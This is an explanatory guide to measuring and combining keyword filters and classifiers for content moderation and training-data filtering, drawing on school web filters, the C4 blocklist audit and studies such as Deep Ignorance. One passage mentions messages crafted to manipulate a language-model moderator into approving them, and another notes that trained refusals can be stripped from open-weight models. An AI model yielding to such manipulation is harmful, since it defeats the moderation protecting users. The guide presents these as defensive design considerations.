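A filter can block a harmless message because a banned string sits inside a longer word, as in "Scunthorpe", or because a banned word has a second, harmless meaning. It can also block a message that uses the word in its usual sense to report abuse, quote it, ask for help with it or reclaim a slur. Whole-word matching prevents only the first of these errors.

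In May 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, was in the news for days over a 260-mile journey during lockdown, but his name was missing from Twitter's trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* (2020) quotes a Guardian article that blamed Twitter's anti-porn filter. Misspellings such as #cummnings and #sackcummimgs trended instead. The filter also kept the correct hashtag out of Twitter's suggestions, so users who typed #dominiccummings were offered a misspelled version, which helped it trend. This suggests a keyword rule rather than a classifier. The misspellings still contain the vulgar word "cum", so the banned string must have been longer, probably "cumming".

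A whole-word rule would have let the name through. But people write hashtags without spaces, so the rule would also miss an obscene word joined to another word. A list of exceptions suits hashtags and usernames better, although someone has to think of the names to include.

Whole-word matching doesn't prevent false matches when a word has two meanings. WIRED's *Inside America’s School Internet Censorship Machine*, published in December 2023, describes an interview with Shellmarie Harris, director of educational technology for the public schools in Albuquerque, New Mexico. During the interview, Harris received an alert that a student was looking at potentially dangerous material. The student had searched for "how to draw grass", and Harris guessed that the software had taken "grass" to mean marijuana.

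GoGuardian is a filter whose maker says it uses machine learning to judge a page's content and context. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records from ten schools showing that keywords had triggered alerts, according to EFF's *GoGuardian*, so the product appears to use both methods. Most of the flagged websites were unobjectionable. EFF repeated the exercise a few months later, after GoGuardian said it had adjusted its keyword dictionary, and found little improvement.

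A regex can also match text that means something other than what it was written to catch. *The 'politsei' problem* (ounapuu.ee, 2025) describes its writer's attempt to buy a used computer on an Estonian marketplace. The listing gave the processor as "Intel i\*-\*\*\*\*", the seller's answer to a question about it was masked the same way, and the writer didn't buy the computer. The marketplace had apparently mistaken the model number for contact details, which such sites hide to stop people from trading elsewhere.

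For about three months in 2023, Albuquerque's schools also used another filter, Blocksi, with the keyword "assault" on its blocklist. The rule wrongly blocked news articles at least 90 times, including stories from CNN and the Associated Press. Those stories were about assault, so neither a whole-word rule nor a list of exceptions would have helped. Blocksi's chief executive told WIRED that the company would not recommend that keyword because it causes "a lot of unintended blocks".

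These errors can do the most harm when the writer wants help. The district's GoGuardian filter blocked an eighth grader's search for "suicide prevention". In the running example, the rule for "kill" would also match "He said he'd kill me, what should I do?", which contains the kind of threat the rule looks for but comes from the person threatened.

### What a blocklist removed from C4

Filters for training data are the easiest to study from outside, because researchers can compare the collection with and without the filter. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, a collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other language models of the time. One of C4's filters dropped every page that contained even one word from a keyword list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

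A search engine first used the list to keep such words out of its autocomplete suggestions. A mistaken match there removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removed the whole page.

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million. But it removed 21% of the text, from 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the pages that stayed averaged about 430. This may be partly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words appear at random, the rule removes about 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages. An operator screening long documents can avoid this by counting hits per thousand words.

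Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages cannot all be counted as mistakes, because the list also covers slurs and the researchers described clusters instead of judging each page.

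The researchers then used 22 regexes for terms related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to measure which mentions of identity were most strongly associated with removal. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a hand check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. For both words, most of the pages checked were sexual or offensive. If each percentage is based on 50 pages, it could be off by 12 or 13 percentage points in either direction, so the difference between the two words may be due to chance.

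The differences by dialect were larger:

| Variety of English | Share of pages that the blocklist removed |
|---|---:|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to a variety with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, so the model probably made more mistakes on web pages than on tweets. They didn't check how many of the removed pages in each variety were harmless, and a higher removal rate doesn't by itself prove a higher error rate. But errors probably explain some of the gap, because the list includes a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the researchers cite evidence that people find it less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

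"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) recommends against using blocklists to build training sets from the web. Dodge and his colleagues expected models trained on the filtered text to do worse on writing from and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this.

### A 2025 comparison of lists and classifiers

Other kinds of filter can remove text unevenly too. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers filtered harmful text. The methods included word lists, toxicity classifiers and "quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. Most of the recent reports described the filtering too vaguely for anyone to repeat it.

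The researchers ran seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024. Each sample had about 103,000 pages and 128,000 mentions of people whom a program could match to Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. The researchers' term "post-colonial" also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Method | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
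|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's blocklist | keywords | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, refined | keywords | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | quality classifier | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
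| Similarity to OpenWebText | quality classifier | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. FastText and profanity-check removed far fewer mentions overall, but the gap between women and men was proportionally wider, so a developer who replaced the list with either of them would lose less text without treating the two groups more equally. Perspective treated them almost equally, with a difference of about four mentions per sample among Westerners and none in the post-colonial group, although Stranisci and Hardmeier write that lists and classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate.

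The words on C4's list that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Among Western women, the occupation that lists and classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor. Part of the gap therefore comes from text that the filters were meant to remove. But HateBase's most common matches included "married to" and "of white", which are not insults in most sentences. The researchers didn't label the removed sentences as harmful or harmless, so the table shows unequal removal but not how much of it was overblocking.

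The quality filters removed far more text, and removed sentences about men more often than sentences about women. They were also poor at finding harmful text. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, discarded 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Random deletion at the same overall rate would have removed about 45% of the flagged sentences.

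These percentages are not comparable with those from the C4 audit, because the lists and classifiers here removed single sentences, while the C4 blocklist removed whole pages. The method also finds only people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men, and misses anyone a page describes but does not name.

### Strictness in school filters

Since the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, schools and libraries in the United States have had to filter the web to receive certain federal funds. Their filters typically sort websites into categories and block the categories the customer selects, and some also accept keywords.

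In December 2002, Richardson and colleagues published a test of such filters on health information in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The filters blocked nearly 9% of sexual-health sites at their least strict settings and about half at their strictest, according to The Advocate's *Study* (2002). The blocked pages included a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on sexually transmitted diseases and a Food and Drug Administration page on birth control. For searches such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", PBS (2002) reports that the filters blocked about 10% of results at the least strict level and 20–27% at the intermediate one.

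The stricter settings produced only a "minimal increase" in the pornography blocked, according to *See No Evil* (2002), a summary from KFF, the health foundation behind the study. An average over all settings would have hidden this, so an operator whose rules have severity grades should measure each grade separately and compare the extra violations it catches with the extra harmless texts it blocks.

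The harm from a wrongful block also depends on whether the person can look elsewhere. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that people without internet access at home were also at the highest risk for some of the medical problems they might want to read about. In Albuquerque twenty years later, many students at one high school had given up on their school laptops and brought their own, but another school didn't allow personal laptops.

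Complaints about overblocking have continued since 2002, though the products have changed. *Online Censorship in Schools Is More Pervasive than Expected, New Data Shows* (The Markup, 2025) reports that about 70% of teachers and students said web filters got in the way of assignments. That figure comes from CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), a summer 2024 survey that included 1,316 students. It measures how often people notice a problem, not how often filters make errors. Filters also still let obscene material through, according to *Parents’ Survey* (Tutor, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

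Counts of blocked requests don't give an error rate either. Albuquerque's GoGuardian filter blocked an average of 4,335 requests a day, while Blocksi blocked more than 137,000. Keywords or web domains that district staff had added caused over 57% of Blocksi's blocks. That strongly suggests careless list-writing, but many of the blocked requests in the district's logs were for advertisements, pop-ups and spam. Without labels, nobody can tell what share of the 137,000 blocks were mistakes.

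Labels do exist for one monitoring system. Lawrence, Kansas, uses Gaggle, which scans what students type, send and search for with AI and alerts staff to signs of danger. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press story (Lurye, 2025), reports more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, so the system's precision was a little over one-third. Its false positive rate is unknown because nobody has published how many harmless texts it scanned. That number was probably very large, which would make the rate very low, but staff still had to look into about 800 false alarms.

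### Running the rule in log-only mode

Staff in the Lawrence school district first saw those alerts after the system had gone live. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* quotes the superintendent as blaming insufficient training. Running the system in log-only mode first would have shown the district how many alerts to expect before anyone had to answer them.

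Before turning on log-only mode, the operator should check how long the rule takes to process each input, since Cloudflare's faulty regex was only logging its matches when it took down the network. A trial of at least a week covers both weekdays and weekends.

For each hit, the log should include the matched string, the whole message, the few messages before it, and the language and community. It should also include the settings that applied to the user and the classifier's decision, so reviewers can later work out the rule's marginal contribution. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) shows why the settings matter. Its reporters obtained records of blocked websites from 16 school districts, but the records didn't distinguish between students, staff and guests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website appeared on the lists, and officials explained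 that only the stricter guest settings had blocked it.

Recall will probably be lower than in these results once the rule starts blocking, because nobody has started respelling the banned word to evade it yet.

### Labelling a sample of hits

Next, the operator draws a random sample of hits from the log and has people label each one as right or wrong. The sample needs to be random because the newest 200 hits, for example, may all come from one argument. If half the hits are copies of one spam message, about half the labels in a random sample will be repeats, so it is better to label that message once, count its copies and sample the rest separately.

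Suppose that 150 of 200 hits are correct. Precision is 75%, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error, with *p* for the precision and *n* for the number of labels, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.06.

The true precision is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. Halving the margin to 3 points would take four times as many labels, or 800. For most decisions about a single rule, 200 labels are enough to tell a good rule from a bad one.

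Labelling mistakes can matter as much as sample size. In the opening example, the rule matched 30 violations and 10 harmless messages. If the labellers wrongly call 3 of the 30 violations harmless, the measured number of false positives rises from 10 to 13 and measured precision falls from 75% to 67.5%. A second person should therefore check every hit the first labels harmless, and some of those labelled as violations. Email services had an advantage because recipients usually know whether a message is spam. Microsoft's *How to measure False Positive rates* describes how Hotmail sent volunteers copies of their own mail and asked whether each one was spam. A moderator reading a stranger's joke may not know whether it is harmless, so the log should include the messages before it.

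If the operator changes the rule after reading the sample, the new version needs a fresh sample. Otherwise the test measures how well the operator has fixed the 50 mistakes already found.

### Labelling a sample of harmless traffic

Precision doesn't measure how many harmless messages a rule lets through. To measure that, the operator needs a sample of ordinary traffic from which people have removed the violations, so that every hit is a false positive. SpamAssassin, a spam filter that scores email with rules, calculates its false positive rate this way from hand-sorted mail, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*.

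Suppose that the rule matches none of 3,000 harmless messages. The formula for the margin of error would wrongly give zero, so the operator instead works out how high the true false positive rate could be before a result with no errors became unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 3,000 messages is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large sample without errors, dividing 3 by the number of messages gives almost the same limit.

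A test that finds no wrongful blocks is weaker evidence than it looks. Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* gives the example of a filter that wrongly catches one message in 2,500. A test of that filter on 2,500 messages will find no errors 36.8% of the time. A sample of 3,000 harmless messages with no errors can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 wrongful blocks a day on a service with a million harmless messages a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless messages without an error.

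Few operators can pay for that many labels, but they can use the log to estimate the false positive rate with fewer. Suppose the rule ran on a million messages, 1% of them violations, and matched 4,000. If labeling 200 of those matches puts precision between 69% and 81%, then between 760 and 1,240 of the 4,000 were wrong. Dividing by the 990,000 harmless messages gives a false positive rate of 0.08–0.13%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the sample of 3,000 because all 200 labels went to messages that the rule had matched.

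The harmless sample is still useful because the operator can run every later version of the rule over it in seconds, with no new labelling, and can use it to test a rule on a platform that can't log all its traffic. The operator can also use the violations removed from the sample to see what the rule misses, but a random sample with 3,000 harmless messages would yield only about 30 violations at a base rate of 1%.

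### Splitting the results by group and topic

An acceptable average can hide a very high error rate for a small group. Suppose that 1% of a service's harmless messages come from a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and that a rule wrongly matches 5% of the harmless messages there and 0.05% of those elsewhere. Out of a million harmless messages, the rule would block 500 from the forum and 495 from everywhere else. The overall error rate is only about 0.1%, but about half of the wrongly blocked messages come from the forum.

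An overall removal rate can hide overblocking of a small group, as figures from the C4 audit show. Pages in African American English made up little more than 0.1% of the collection before blocklist filtering and 0.07% afterward. If the blocklist had removed all of them, the overall removal rate would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The importance of the legitimate messages a filter blocks can matter more than their number. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, an early test of learned spam filters, found that they could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate email, and that the lost messages were perhaps less critical. A keyword rule for self-harm tends to block more critical messages, because the people most likely to use the word include those who need help.

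A random sample of 3,000 harmless messages would contain only about 30 from the support forum. Even if the rule wrongly matched 5% of harmless forum messages, it would have a 21% chance of matching none of those 30. The operator should therefore sample each important group separately. If the rule matches none of 300 harmless forum messages, its error rate there is below about 1%. To calculate the overall error rate, the operator then has to weight each group by its share of the traffic, because the groups are no longer sampled in proportion to it.

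An operator can group messages by the identities they mention and the variety of English they use, as Dodge and colleagues did, rather than by guesses about who wrote them, which those researchers considered infeasible and ethically questionable. The operator can also group messages by language, community, and topics such as news, health and schoolwork. People have to label each group's hits as well as count them, because a group with more hits may just contain more violations. If an operator compares twenty groups, about one is likely to look unusually bad by chance, so the operator can draw a second sample from that group before changing anything.

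Grouping false alarms by topic often shows what to fix. In Lawrence, more than 200 of the roughly 800 false alarms came from students' homework, so changing how the system treated schoolwork could have removed about a quarter of them.

Rare uses of a word may not appear even in separate samples, so the operator can also write test messages for each new keyword. For "kill", these might include the word "skill", a question about how to kill a frozen Linux process, the title *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a news report that quotes a threat, and a request for help from someone who has just been threatened. These messages can't be used to estimate an error rate because they don't show how common each kind is. But if the rule matches the request for help, the operator learns before launch that blocking every match would also block people who are asking for help.

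## Letting a rule block, escalate or override

A rule with 75% precision may be too inaccurate to block messages by itself but accurate enough to decide which ones deserve a second look. An operator who also runs a classifier can combine the two in three ways:

- Either layer may block. The rule and the classifier both check every message, and the service blocks any message that either of them flags.
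- The rule escalates. It checks every message, and only its hits go on to the classifier, which decides.
- The rule overrides. The classifier judges every message, and a rule can then change the verdict in one direction, for example from "allow" to "block" but never back.

### A million messages

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 10,000 of which are violations. Its rule has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the two make mistakes independently, though real layers seldom do.

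If either layer can block a message, the classifier catches 9,000 violations and the rule catches 300 (30%) of the remaining 1,000. The classifier also wrongly blocks 9,900 harmless messages, and the rule wrongly blocks about 980 (0.1%) of the 980,100 harmless messages that the classifier lets through.

If the rule escalates, the classifier checks only the rule's 3,990 hits, of which 3,000 are violations and 990 are harmless. It blocks 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless messages.

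| System | Violations caught | Harmless messages blocked | Messages the classifier reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule alone | 3,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Either may block | 9,300 | 10,880 | 996,010 if the rule runs first |
| Rule escalates | 2,700 | 10 | 3,990 |

When either layer can block a message, running the rule first saves little money because the classifier still has to process 99.6% of the messages. Escalation avoids nearly all of the classifier's work and wrongly blocks almost no messages, but it misses 7,300 violations, compared with 1,000 for the classifier alone.

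An override that can only turn "allow" into "block" blocks the same messages as letting either layer block. The two designs differ in the order of the checks and in what the system records. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming guide from the workflow software company Temporal, has a language model sort each message into "safe", "review" or "block". Fixed rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. In the guide's example, the model labels a friendly product review "safe", but a rule changes the verdict to "block" because the text contains an email address. The system stores the model's verdict and reasoning next to the rule's, so a moderator can later see that the two verdicts differed.

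Temporal recommends this because a message can contain text that manipulates the model into approving it, and such text has no effect on a regex. The guide is an illustration and includes no measurements. In its example, the two layers also apply different policies. The model correctly classified the review as harmless, but the review contained contact details, which the rule detected.

A rule can also override the classifier to allow messages it would block. If the classifier keeps flagging a suicide helpline's standard reply, a rule can allow that exact text. The rule should match the whole message, because if it allowed any message containing the helpline's name, people could get a threat through by adding the name.

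### Narrow lists and broad lists

A list that blocks messages or overrides the classifier should be narrow and precise, because nothing corrects its mistakes. A list that escalates messages to the classifier should be broad, because the classifier can release a harmless message that the list matched but can't catch a violation that the list doesn't send it.

The next table compares three lists, each placed in front of the same classifier, again assuming independent mistakes. The narrow list might contain a few unmistakable threats, and the broad list every word connected with violence.

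| List | Recall | False positive rate | If it may block: extra catches | If it may block: extra wrongful blocks | If it escalates: violations caught | If it escalates: messages the classifier reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 5% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 450 | 510 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 980 | 2,700 | 3,990 |
| Broad | 98% | 8% | 980 | 78,400 | 8,820 | 89,000 |

The broad list would be a very bad blocking rule, adding 80 wrongful blocks for every extra violation caught. As an escalation rule, it cuts the classifier's work by 91% and misses only 180 of the 9,000 violations that the classifier would have caught alone. The narrow list is a reasonable blocking rule but a poor escalation rule, because 95% of violations would never reach the classifier. An operator can therefore keep both lists, using the narrow one to block and the broad one to escalate.

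A learned first stage also benefits from flagging broadly. Anthropic protects its Claude models with a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that more false positives are acceptable at the first stage because the system escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them.

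Developers sometimes block with a broad list anyway when they filter training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a handwritten list for removing text about AI systems and other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers aimed to match all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also matched technical documents and essays about software, ecology and the military. Few chat services could accept a rule that removed a tenth of all messages.

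### Measuring marginal contribution

When either layer may block, adding the medium list blocks 300 more violations and 980 more harmless messages. Only 23% of the messages that the list alone blocks are violations, although its overall precision is 75%, because the classifier already blocks most of the violations that the list matches but almost none of the harmless messages.

It is not enough to show that adding the rule raises recall from 90% to 93%, because it also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The operator could have caught more violations without any rule by lowering the classifier's threshold. A fair test compares the two systems at the same false positive rate:

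1. Run both layers on the same traffic, recording the rule's hits and the classifier's scores.
2. Take the messages that the rule matches and the classifier lets through. Label a sample and estimate how many are violations and how many are harmless. In the example, the answers are 300 and 980.
3. Starting at the classifier's threshold, work down through the scores, labelling samples, until the range covered contains 980 harmless messages. Estimate how many violations it contains.
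4. Compare the two groups of violations. If the second contains fewer than 300, the rule is worth more than a lower threshold. If it contains more, the operator would do better to lower the threshold and drop the rule.

Sampling keeps the amount of labelling manageable. The rule's group has only 1,280 messages, and labelling 200 of them would give an estimate of between about 225 and 375 violations in the group. The number in the second group depends on the classifier. If its scores for harmless and violating messages followed two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold that far would catch about 60 more violations, far fewer than the rule would add. A rule whose catches overlapped more with the classifier's could add fewer than the lower threshold would.

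Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Their main filter was a small language model fine-tuned to score documents. They also tried using a list of names connected with such weapons to flag documents in parallel.

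The team trained new models on data filtered at several thresholds, then tested them on questions about weapons and about ordinary chemistry and biology. The results show how much harmless knowledge each filter removes for a given reduction in dangerous knowledge, which serves the same purpose as comparing false positive rates. Adding the list did not consistently improve this tradeoff. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the harmful text that contained the names. At the threshold they chose, filtering with the classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

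They also tried a two-stage filter that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, to the small classifier. It did worse than the small classifier alone, even though Claude had scored slightly higher in an earlier test (an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94). Language models had written the documents in that test, and real web pages may differ enough to change the ranking. An operator choosing a second stage should test it on text that the first stage has escalated.

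### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published case of a word list that escalates to a classifier, though it concerns training data rather than live speech. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train a language model that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. Anyone can remove the trained refusals from a model with downloadable weights, but it is harder to extract knowledge that the model never had.

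A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated the word list:

1. It read 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats, and extracted technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary writing.
2. It then looked at each term by itself and judged whether the term was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers compared how often each term appeared in the marked papers and in general biology papers, and dropped terms that were too common in the general ones.

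This left 6,178 terms. Some are specific, such as "phlebovirus", a genus of viruses, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", appear in a lot of harmless research.

The filter escalated any document containing at least two listed terms. Of the 410 million documents in the main training stage, 91.58% contained fewer than two and went into the training data without further review. The other 8.42%, about 35 million documents, could go to a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It processed long documents in pieces and rejected a document if any piece scored above the threshold.

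In the shorter second stage of training, which used more scientific text, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, while the list followed by the classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore released nearly half of the documents the list flagged.

#### Precision and recall

O'Brien and colleagues report precision and recall for the list but not for the classifier. On a test set made up mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision. Given the make-up of the test set, it matched about half of the harmless documents. When they added ordinary web pages, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%.

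The second recall figure does not measure how often the list misses web pages, because the researchers took the added pages from documents that the list had already escalated. The first figure is better evidence because the list's terms came from other papers, but those papers were of the same kind. A web page that explained a dangerous technique in everyday words could easily contain fewer than two of the terms.

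Precision on ordinary web text was probably far below 44%. With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage, or about one in nine of the list's hits. The researchers normally used a much stricter threshold of 0.0105, because they preferred removing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones. As a result, the two layers together rejected some obviously harmless documents, including a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

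#### What the models knew

The researchers trained a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model for each combination of filters. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, in two formats, and removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Guessing would score 25%. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. The last row, for the looser threshold of 0.5, comes from the download page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

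| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the second stage | Dangerous knowledge | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| List | List, then classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| List, then classifier | List | 31.0% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| List, then classifier at 0.5 | List, then classifier at 0.5 | 33.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% |

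All four stricter filters removed roughly 60–67% of the dangerous knowledge beyond chance. They differ by about a point, which is too little to rank them with only around a thousand questions and one model per setting. The classifier may have preserved a little general knowledge. MMLU was 43.2% in both settings that used the list alone in the second stage, and 43.9% and 44.8% in those where the strict classifier reviewed the list's hits. The larger swings in the general score come mainly from one reading test.

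The loosest filter removed about a ninth as many documents as the list did in the main stage and about a fifth as many in the second, yet it achieved about 60% of the list's reduction in dangerous knowledge. Much of the relevant material was therefore in the small group of documents that the classifier scored highest.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that removing around a tenth of the data did less harm than the team expected, and concludes that filtering too little is the more common problem. That conclusion applies only to training data. A model can learn most general facts from other pages, but when a filter removes someone's harmless message, the remaining messages don't make up for the loss.

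The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, since the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related biology papers. But they could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering the training data doesn't replace checking a deployed model's inputs and outputs.

#### Cost

Building the filter and using the classifier in both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Running the classifier accounted for less than a third of that. Llama models used most of the rest to label and rewrite documents for training the classifier. With the classifier in the second stage only, the total was 0.61%.

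Counting calculations understates the chip time that filtering took, because filtering used its chips less efficiently than training did. The filtering run used 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. If the classifier accounted for most of the filtering time, having it read every document could have taken longer than the training. The list therefore probably saved enough chip time to be worth having, although one filtered collection can be used to train many models.

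The study can't show whether the list improved the filtering itself, because every filtered model's data went through the list first and none was filtered by the classifier alone.

Removing whole documents also discards any harmless text in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers that mark individual tokens instead, with medicine as the subject to remove. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A document-level filter must therefore either discard much non-medical text or let many medical passages through.

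### Violations that the list never escalates

If the classifier sees only text that matches a keyword list, it never sees violations that contain no listed term. "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be a threat, but a list of violent words wouldn't catch it. If the list's recall is 30%, the whole system's recall can't exceed 30%, however good the classifier is.

Such a gap can cover an entire language. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using 795 keywords to find cybersecurity text in training data. After the first passes, the team noticed that the filter was missing relevant text in other languages because every keyword was in English, and they corrected this before their final count. Reviewing the hits would not have revealed the problem, because the missing documents were not among them.

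An operator can measure the gap by also sending the classifier a random sample of the unmatched messages. In the million-message example, 996,010 messages contain no match, and 7,000 of them are violations. A 1% sample would have 9,960 messages, including about 70 violations. The classifier would flag 63 of the violations and about 99 harmless messages, and people could label all 162 in a few hours. Multiplying the 63 by 100 gives an estimate of 6,300 violations that the classifier would have caught if it had received every unmatched message. The operator can also read the 63 violations to find words to add to the list.

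The gap is less serious when either layer may block, or when a rule can override the classifier only to block a message, because the classifier also checks the messages that the list misses. An operator who can afford to run a small classifier on every message can therefore avoid the gap, and escalate only from that classifier to a large model or a person.

### Escalation by a model's own uncertainty

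That later step doesn't need a word list. In the simplest version, the service allows messages with low scores, blocks those with high scores and escalates those in between, for example from 0.4 to 0.8. A veiled threat that the classifier scores at 0.6 can reach a reviewer even if it contains no listed words.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, developed a more elaborate version for language models whose decisions people can review. It works like this:

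1. The language model reads every item and answers with a single digit. The digits stand for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the policy doesn't settle this".
2. The system records how much probability the model gave to each possible answer, along with the model's own statement of its confidence.
3. A second, much simpler model uses these signals to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It has learned to do this from items with known answers.
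4. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person. Otherwise the answer stands.

The threshold for sending an item to human review depends on the costs of reviews and mistakes. Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected mistake, which they valued by the business lost when customers leave. If a review always finds the right answer, it is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is above 64%. The best threshold in their tests was near 0.5, which sends more items to reviewers. This is probably because their formula counts each mistake a reviewer catches as a saving, as well as counting each undetected mistake as a cost. If an undetected mistake cost ten times as much as a review, a review would be worth its cost when the chance of a mistake was above 10%.

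They tested the method on models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and reported a better balance of accuracy and cost than with any single measure of uncertainty. Asking the models to reason step by step made them overconfident, so the reported results use direct answers. The two "unsure" answers also help with routing because, unlike a keyword match, they show why an item is uncertain. Items without enough evidence can go to senior reviewers, and items that the policy doesn't settle can go to the people who write it.

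This kind of escalation saves reviewers' time, but it saves less computation than a word list because the language model has to process every message first. It also misses messages that the model misclassifies with high confidence. For example, if the model treats a new slang term as an innocent word, it may give the message a very low score, and no reviewer will see it. A moderator who knows the term can add it to a rule that escalates every match, whatever the model's score. The service then sends a message to a person if the model's score is uncertain or the rule matches, so each method catches some messages that the other misses.

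## Testing whether the classifier corrects the filter's mistakes

Escalating a rule's hits protects harmless messages only if the classifier clears them. In the million-message example, the classifier blocked 10 of the 990 harmless messages the rule matched, because the example assumed that the two layers make mistakes independently. A classifier that has learned to associate the same words with harm would block far more.

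### When both layers err on the same texts

The next table covers only the 990,000 harmless messages. The rule still matches 990 of them and the classifier would still flag 9,900 (1%), but now those 9,900 include half of the 990 messages that the rule matches by mistake.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier clears | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule hits | 495 | 495 | 990 |
| Rule does not hit | 9,405 | 979,605 | 989,010 |
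| Total | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

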